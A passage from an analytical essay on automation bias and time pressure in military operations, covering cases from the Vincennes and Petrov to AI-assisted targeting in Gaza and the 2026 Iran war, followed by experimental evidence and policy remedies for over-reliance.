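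Even with cheap interceptors, a defender needs enough of them and enough crews to launch them. Where friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky, the defender also cannot fire at every track. It has to sort the tracks first, and a mistake by the filter can kill the people it was supposed to protect.

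## What happened in real military operations

Crews in combat face large amounts of data, short deadlines and fear at the same time, and investigators can rarely say which of these caused a mistake. The cases can still be compared by how much information arrived, how much time people had, what the tool showed, whether anyone checked its output, and whether the enemy's speed set the deadline. Official inquiries cover most of the older cases in detail. For Gaza and the 2026 war with Iran, most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and soldiers who spoke to reporters.

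### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's AEGIS system had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending and speeding up as it approached.

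The crew of the *Vincennes* had much to attend to and little time. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and turning sharply to bring a gun to bear. It shot down the airliner about seven minutes after take-off. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

The crew tried to identify the aircraft, but every check failed. They called it by radio and got no answer. A petty officer missed it in a list of airline flights. He also read a military IFF code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The equipment was still set to the airport's range after the airliner had left. Fogarty's team wrote that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role."

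AEGIS did not recommend an attack, so the crew's error did not come from following its advice. They might have held fire if they had relied more on its altitude readings and less on what they expected to see. But their ship's large screens did not show altitude. To see that the airliner was climbing, someone in the middle of a gun battle had to read its altitude from a small display, remember the number and compare it with the next one. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

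Rogers believed that the supposed fighter might attack his ship, and its speed limited his time to decide. At about 380 knots, an aircraft covers ten nautical miles in roughly a minute and a half.

The disaster led the Navy to fund a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress). Its researchers studied how crews judge ambiguous tracks with little time and developed training for teams under stress. They also built a prototype display that plotted a track's altitude over time and listed the evidence for and against the track being hostile. Cannon-Bowers and Salas collected much of the work in *Making Decisions Under Stress* (1998).

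### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Stanislav Petrov also disbelieved his equipment, but in his case the equipment was wrong. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. He had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

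Petrov had little information: five alerts, which the system rated as highly reliable, and a report from radar operators that they could see nothing. The radar report was weak evidence against an attack, because missiles launched from the United States would not yet have come into view. Waiting for a better check would have used up some of the time the Soviet leadership had to respond, and in a real attack the enemy's speed would have determined how long that was.

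Petrov relied largely on what he knew before the alert. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Such expectations strongly affect how likely an alert is to be genuine. Suppose the system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. An alert is then genuine only about 1% of the time if the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000, but about half the time if the chance is one in 1,000, as an officer might fear during a crisis. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been absolutely sure, and put the odds at 50-50.

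Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people imagine someone like Petrov when they ask for a human in the loop. He is a poor guide to what most officers would do. His story is famous because he turned out to be right, and much of it rests on his own recollections decades later. Still, it shows that people do not always defer to a machine when they have little time to decide.

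### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot crews in the Iraq War had even less time to respond to a wrong classification. On 23 March 2003, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own.

According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide before they fired. They had queried the Tornado's IFF and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. Their battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it harder to get a wider picture from headquarters.

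This was a commission error, but the crew had checked, and the check seemed to support the tool's output. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But waiting would have been dangerous if a missile had been coming. The board also found that training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The crew can therefore fairly be said to have relied on a wrong output under time pressure, but it is less clear that they could have known better.

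On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software. The designers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, which leave operators little time to intervene. During the war, however, Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

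This imbalance can make an accurate system dangerous. If the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties. With only nine real missiles, almost a third of its missile alarms would be friendly aircraft. With 900 real missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be. Crews trained for a war with 900 missiles could sensibly accept an alarm without much thought, but that habit would be far more dangerous in a war with nine.

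The task force also judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. A crew that stopped to question every alarm might have avoided shooting down the Tornado but let a missile through.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The enemy's speed played a clearer part in December 2024, when another AEGIS cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 while helping to protect an aircraft carrier from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those the Houthis had fired at the carrier group that day, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

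The Houthis had responded to American strikes sooner than the Navy expected, so commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to object. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two were still in the air, labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship then targeted both.

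Investigators partly blamed an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This resembles an omission error. The crew took the absence of a friendly label as information about the aircraft, when it may only have reflected an equipment fault. More data would have helped them if it had been the right data.

The investigators found that the captain had lost track of the situation, that his team could not help him catch up, and that even under that pressure his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", The Washington Times (2025) reported. It is unclear from the available accounts whether software or a person first labelled the jet a missile, so the case is better evidence of misplaced trust in sensors than of following a recommendation.

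Two incidents in Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran are harder to interpret. In the first, the United States and Kuwait acknowledged friendly fire. Many commentators blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. If the newspaper's sources are right, a Patriot operator's trust in the system's software played no part in the incident.

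In the second case, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba on 1 March 2026. Radar did not detect the drone, and soldiers left their bunkers after an "all clear" about 20 minutes before it hit, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). If whoever gave the all clear relied on the lack of a radar detection, this was an omission error. The Army's heavily redacted report does not establish what that decision was based on.

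### Target lists in Gaza

An army choosing targets has more control over the pace of its decisions than an air-defence operator, who has to respond to whatever flies towards her. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system now produced 100 in a day.

The best-known account of how people handled the output of automated targeting tools is an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that used surveillance data to rate how likely each person in Gaza was to belong to an armed group. They said that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved Lavender for general use after a check on a sample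 found that it was right about 90% of the time.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The sources said the main check before approval was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups' fighters were men. Keating summarises the allegation as officers acting as a "rubber stamp". Checking the target's sex could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but could not distinguish a fighter from a male civil servant with the same name.

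If the error rate on the whole list matched the sample's, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it. Being on the list did not always lead to a strike, so this figure is not an estimate of deaths. Nobody has published the sample or the definition of an error.

The Israeli military disputes the central claims. It told reporters that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and this one as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law. Both accounts could be partly true, since analysts could have examined each target independently but only briefly.

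The officers' figures give little reason to think that the enemy's speed forced them to approve targets in 20 seconds. Fifty such approvals take about 17 minutes, which leaves most of a working day. The officers may have had many other duties, and a strike on a person may have to happen while his location is known. But his membership in an armed group rarely changes from hour to hour, so an analyst could check it in advance. The sources described pressure from superiors to supply more targets, which is more like the raised productivity target at the software company than the time pressure of an incoming missile.

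### The 2026 war with Iran

US forces used similar tools on a larger scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. Maven began as software for classifying objects in drone footage. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told the Carnegie Endowment that Maven's leaders later pushed for a single digital map of the battlefield that included AI, a decision that was controversial within the team.

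By 2026 Maven combined more than 150 data inputs. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation republished by the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of how planners used it. Staff had previously taken hours to list proposed targets and assess how each would serve the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

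US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Pentagon later gave a total of 13,000 for the first weeks of the war, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays an article in The Atlantic. Planners had chosen many of the targets beforehand and different teams worked at the same time, so the 86-second average is not the time someone had to consider each target.

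In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said the AI tools could sift through vast amounts of data in seconds. He said people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. His statement does not cover what those people checked before they decided.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

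Early reports pointed to outdated intelligence and did not establish that Maven had nominated the school. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry, that the site was still listed as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. On this account, the mistake originated in a database maintained by people, and Maven reproduced it in its recommendations.

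People had plenty of chances to correct the record. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and new entrances separated it from the compound by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 a US analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

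The same article cites an earlier New York Times report that targeting officials had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, since a picture from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The officials may have failed to update their data and used images older than the report suggests, or the people who looked at the images may have misread them.

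The officials also told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If the officials are right, staff made an unusual kind of omission error, because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance from a system that, according to its maker, was not responsible for giving warnings.

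Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, although a human review might have caught the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Their reviews were not compulsory but had become routine, and they included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

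The speed of the Iran campaign had little to do with the deadline. The administration demanded an overwhelming attack in the last days of February, and planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That was a reason to hit many targets at once, but the United States chose the day, and buildings, unlike missile launchers, cannot be moved. Ten people could have checked 1,000 targets for six minutes each in ten hours, though this would have caught the error only if the check included a recent image or the 2019 note.

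It is also uncertain whether planners without Maven would have spared the school. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed on planners' reliance on outdated maps and databases. Slower work gives more people a chance to notice a mistake, but they may all consult the same faulty record. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, held the command responsible and said there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also called targeting a withered career field, which he had struggled to staff as early as 2017.

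A United Nations fact-finding mission went further, concluding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It reached the same conclusion about another strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman rejected the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

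The Pentagon has not published its own findings. In October 2026, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that officials intended to withhold the nearly finished report until after the US elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. In late November, the Pentagon had still not given an official cause, according to 72news.ru. The finding of over-reliance therefore rests on what anonymous officials have told reporters, which nobody outside the inquiry can yet check against the evidence.

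### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military had claimed that the ship, then in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

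An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays these details from CNN, which could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

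Military officials believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Four sources described these preparations, and two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it and found the error. CNN does not explain why they looked again, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

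Keating says the episode appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, who apparently let the chatbot's conclusion replace a proper reading of the evidence, but it fits the officials who received the report less well. They trusted a familiar format and an institution because they thought they were reading a colleague's ordinary assessment. Unlike air-defence operators, who know that the recommendations they receive come from software, the officials did not know a tool was involved, so they had no reason to test its output.

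Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. Officials familiar with the systems also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

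Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the ship's speed forced anyone to skip a check. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 360 nautical miles in a day, so there were probably hours or days to compare the report with the manifest. There could have been a deadline if the ship was about to reach port, but the sources mention none. It is also unknown whether the analyst had a large backlog or a demanding superior.

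### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the two incidents in Kuwait, about which too little is public.

| Case | Information | Time | Tool's output | Checking | Did the enemy's speed set the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five alerts | Minutes | Wrong | Radar operators saw nothing | It would have in a real attack |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | A gun battle and an approaching aircraft | Under four minutes | Correct altitude and civilian code | Several attempts, all unsuccessful | Partly, though the fighter was imaginary |
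| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | One track and poor communications | About one minute | Wrong | No IFF reply | It would have if the missile had been real |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Up to 37,000 names, according to officers | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | About 10% wrong, according to officers | Disputed | No sign of it |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | An air attack and returning jets | Short | Friendly jets marked "unknown" | Crew wrongly believed the equipment worked | Partly |
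| Minab, 2026 | More than 1,000 targets in a day | Minutes to prepare target lists | Recommended a site from an outdated record | No civilian-harm review | Mostly not |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A manifest, public sources and secret intelligence | Unknown | Wrong | Late but successful | No sign of it |

The Tornado is the clearest case of people following a wrong output because they had almost no time. Minab is probably a similar case, if the officials' account of the inquiry is accurate, but the pressure there came from American orders and the size of the attack. The *Gettysburg* is also a case of reliance under pressure, even if no software recommended firing, because a hurried crew relied on equipment that was not working as they believed.

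By contrast, Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* did not follow their systems. Petrov's system was wrong, but the data available to the crew were correct. A rule that operators should distrust their equipment would have supported Petrov's decision but would not have protected the passengers of Flight 655.

The Gaza case remains undecided because the officers and the military disagree about what the system did and how much analysts checked. The case of the Chinese ship is a good example of misplaced trust, but there is no public evidence that overload or a deadline caused it. The friendly fire in Kuwait cannot be classified until investigators establish which weapon was responsible.

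These cases cannot show how much a deadline increases reliance, because no second crew faced the same decision with more time. They also cannot show how often reliance ends badly, because inquiries and reporters concentrate on disasters and near misses and give little attention to crews that correctly accept a recommendation in one minute.

These operations provide even less evidence about dependence. The *Gettysburg* case comes closest to a test. Its crew lost the shared picture for about three hours and afterwards could not reliably tell friend from enemy, but poor leadership and poor communication also contributed. In Iran, Maven kept working, so the war did not test whether Centcom's remaining staff could have prepared the same attack by hand.

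## What reduces dependence and what it costs in time

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Telling them to check more carefully would have achieved little unless they had a way to check in seconds. The value of a remedy for over-reliance therefore depends on both how much over-reliance it removes and how much time it takes. Few experiments measure both. Even a remedy that stops an operator from accepting bad advice can leave her unable to work without the tool.

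### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

People who commit to an answer before they see a tool's advice tend to copy fewer of its mistakes, but they have to work through the problem themselves first. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured how much time this takes in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Online participants played doctors to sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out the best medicine in each puzzle. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, with a reason that participants could verify. Some participants saw the advice along with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

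In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer set to the recommended one minute per puzzle, which turned red when the minute ran out, though they could carry on. Over-reliance was measured as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that matched the participant's answer. Participants scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for an inferior one.

| | Over-reliance | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
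|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice first | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Timer, advice first | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |
| Timer, no AI | – | 44 | 0.51 |

With a timer, answering first cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points but took a third longer, and the scores did not differ significantly. The order made no significant difference without a timer.

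At these speeds, a hurried participant would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with advice first, and about 22 when answering first. Seeing advice first earns about 22 points and loses 7.6 to errors, while answering first earns about 17 and loses 5.2. Answering first is therefore better only if a lost point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good. Errors in air defence can easily do that much harm, but an operator who gets a new track every 41 seconds cannot spend 55 seconds on each.

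An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Over-reliance on advice shown first did not rise significantly in the timed blocks. However, people who had worked against the timer kept working faster after it was removed. This is some evidence that habits formed during a temporary backlog can last, and that removing a deadline may not restore people's earlier care.

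A tool could save time by delaying its advice only when the delay helps. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Among the half of participants who over-relied most, delaying the advice raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% under time pressure. The other half did about as well when the advice came first, and they were faster. This analysis was exploratory. A real tool would also have to recognise hard cases before anyone had solved them.

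### Giving information without a recommendation

Designers can also leave out the recommendation and have the tool only organise the evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this on 35 clinicians trained to treat severe injuries. Each worked through 12 simulated emergencies, modelled on real cases at a children's hospital, and decided whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A spoken report described the patient for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

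Participants had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also made recommendations at the end of the report, and 75% of these were correct. The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information plus recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so the information may have had no effect. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, and neither display significantly changed how long decisions took.

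Wrong recommendations could have caused at most eight errors in the 71 decisions where clinicians saw one. In two, the clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in six they saw the recommendation before giving a first answer, which was wrong. In another 26, they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. The clinicians ignored good advice more often. In 66 decisions they first answered wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, and they changed their answer in only 15.

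Earlier experiments reviewed by Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that hurried people tend to stay with whichever answer came first, the tool's or their own. Asking operators for their judgement before showing them the tool's answer may therefore replace some over-reliance on the tool with under-reliance.

The clinicians could form their own view without losing time because the evidence reached them gradually. In a third of the decisions with recommendations, they had moved on before the advice appeared. An air-defence operator who receives the track and the recommendation together has no time between the two to form a view.

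The recommendations may also have helped less than the odds suggest. When clinicians chose their final answer before the report ended, they were right in 64% of the cases with recommendations and 55% of the cases with information alone, although the two displays were the same until the report ended. Some of this gap would come from clinicians who corrected wrong early answers after seeing the advice, but some may be chance.

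### Explanations and attention cues

A tool's explanation can save the operator time if it points her to evidence she would otherwise have to find. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a tool's choice of unmanned vehicle for a mission. When the tool showed more of its reasoning, people judged its advice more accurately. The shorter deadline made them less accurate and raised their workload, and the explanation did not offset this.

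Suppose, for illustration, that an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85% when people have 25 seconds, and from 70% to 75% when they have 12. The explanation helps equally in both cases, but people with less time are still ten points less accurate. In a related experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that people also made correct decisions faster when given explanations, so explanations may not add any time.

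According to *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), how well people use an explanation may depend on how well they control their attention, which could matter when choosing and training operators. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes a more direct approach, in which participants whose trust in the tool was misplaced received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully, though an operator with 12 seconds could do little with that instruction.

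Omission errors need a different remedy, because the operator has no recommendation to question. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested a display that directs the operator's attention. Twenty-five students, most of them in military training, protected a simulated convoy by watching several large screens while an eye tracker followed their gaze. If a student failed to notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display drew attention to it with a message, a colour change or blinking. Each student completed one trial with these cues and one without.

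Overall, students scored significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only among those who had the cues in their second trial. One explanation is that cues and practice helped by similar amounts. Students who had the cues second would then have benefited from both in the same trial, while for the other students, practice would have made up for losing the cues. The cues did not significantly change how soon students made their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of the students did not notice them, so the cues probably added little time.

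The researchers measured performance, not reliance. An operator who learns that the display will flag whatever she overlooks has less reason to scan the screen herself. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected, mistakenly, that Maven would flag stale intelligence. Cues could therefore reduce omission errors while they work but also increase dependence.

### Payment, feedback and training

A well-designed display makes checking easier, but people also need a reason to check. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave repeated their chatbot experiment with 450 people and no deadline. They paid 238 of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each problem whether their answer was right. The other 212 received no feedback and no payment for accuracy.

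| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed correct advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy on the problem without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of all advice. They still accepted most of the wrong advice. Their accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 percentage points, which suggests that much of the improvement came from thinking harder in general. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The extra thought presumably also took time that an operator with ten seconds to decide does not have.

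The feedback was unusually informative because the chatbot was wrong so often. If a tool were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the feedback would almost always confirm its answers and might lead an operator to check less.

Combat rarely provides this kind of feedback. If an operator fires at a track, the wreckage may fall in enemy territory, and if she holds fire and the aircraft leaves, she may never learn what it was. Investigations are also slow, as the Minab inquiry shows.

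Instructors can provide the missing feedback in training by using recorded tracks whose identity they know. Airports use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then shows the screener whether he caught them. Training can also include many more tool errors than a crew would see in war, which gives the crew more to learn from but may make them too distrustful of a good tool.

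Teaching people about AI may reduce over-reliance only if they learn enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make sceptical people over-reliant. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's existing knowledge and did not assign them to courses, so other differences between the groups could explain the pattern.

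### Limits, samples and practice

Organisations can also change how many decisions each operator receives and which ones she checks. These measures are mostly proposals, although related experiments support some of them.

One way to reduce dependence is to limit the number of recommendations each operator handles. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught automation failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do, which suggests that a lighter load would help. If a full check takes six minutes, an operator can handle ten recommendations an hour. A cell that receives 60 an hour and now has one operator would then need six, or would have to leave 50 recommendations waiting each hour.

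Sorting recommendations by consequence needs no extra staff. Suppose that ten of the 60 recommendations are strikes and the other 50 are steps the unit can reverse, such as sending a drone to watch a different road. The tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and a full check finds 80% of its errors. If one operator chooses her ten checks at random, she misses about 0.87 wrong strikes an hour. If she checks only the strikes, that falls to 0.2, but the errors she misses among the reversible steps rise from about 4.3 to 5.

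This works only if someone first sorts the recommendations correctly. Labelling a building as a military facility in a database is reversible only until planners act on the label.

Full checks of a random sample mainly measure how often the tool is wrong. Another team can do them afterwards, which takes none of the operator's time but is too late to prevent the errors they find. If 100 checks that would catch any error find none, the organisation can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks, or 300 hours of work at six minutes each. The sample must also include items that the filter discarded, or the team will learn nothing about omission errors.

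Commanders can make some judgements before the time pressure begins. For example, a rule might forbid firing at a track in a civilian air corridor unless a second sensor confirms it is hostile. The operator can then apply the rule in seconds, even if commanders debated it for weeks. But an enemy who discovers the rule can send its aircraft along the corridor.

Regular practice without the tool is the only one of these measures aimed directly at dependence. If a crew handles half as many tracks by hand as with the tool, and works by hand one shift in ten, it loses 5% of its output. Since 2013, the US aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Managers may find the practice easy to cut because they see the lost output every month but see the benefit only when the tool fails.

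In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes after-action reports, independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure, and compulsory human verification of lethal actions. The reports and boards could supply some of the feedback that combat does not provide. Compulsory verification would achieve little unless commanders also allowed time for it.

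### Buying time

Sometimes a force can extend the deadline. The air-defence operator had 200 seconds when her radar detected an aircraft 60 kilometres away. A second radar 60 kilometres further forward would give her 400 seconds. She could then complete a six-minute check, if she and her interceptor could act within the remaining 40 seconds.

A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike does not have to respond at once. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles in silos and an attack would destroy 90 of them. Waiting ten minutes to confirm an alert could then mean losing 90 missiles. If the country instead keeps most of them on submarines at sea, so that an attack would destroy only ten, its leaders can more easily wait and treat an alert like Petrov's as a possible malfunction. But they have to pay for the submarines, and their means of sending orders must also survive.

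Companies can gain time to test software patches in the same way. In the earlier example, a week of testing was too risky because it left a 5% chance of an attack costing $1 million. If good backups and isolated systems limited the damage to $10,000, the expected loss from the delay would fall from $50,000 to $500. That is less than the $1,000 expected loss from installing the patch untested, so the company could reasonably test it first.

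Rivals can also agree to give each other more time. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Some of these could reach their targets in roughly ten minutes, compared with about 30 for an intercontinental missile. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch their destruction. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

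A promise to keep people checking a tool's output is much harder to verify than an agreement about where missiles may stand. In the two-player example, both rivals would prefer human pace, but each has to believe that the other has not switched to machine pace. The switch may only require changing a software setting, which an operator can do as soon as the inspectors leave. Neither side would want to show the other its targeting software, since an enemy who knows how it works can deceive it. Response times in peacetime prove little, because a force could automate during a crisis. A human signature on every decision would not show that anyone had checked it. Agreements on missile placement may therefore be a more practical way to gain time for decisions.

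Keating mentions a 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This keeps the decision with people but does not give them more time to make it.

### What the law requires

The main legal rules require human oversight but don't specify how much time it needs. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, once its duties on high-risk systems take effect, providers must design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This roughly doubles the staff time per match, and two people looking at the same poor image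 may make the same mistake. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the air-defence operator.

The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and adequate training. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from this review, including those that protect bases and ships against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers. Operators have the least time to check the system's decisions during such attacks. Because the directive covers weapons, a tool that only prepares target lists may fall outside it.

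### Redesigning oversight

In an October 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Dan Summers calls for redesigning oversight to suit machine speed. He distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise. His example is a lawful strike on an enemy commander that would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks. Summers thinks a person has to judge whether such a strike is wise.

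He also proposes using a separate AI system to test each of the targeting software's recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, point out relevant precedents and warn of objections from allies.

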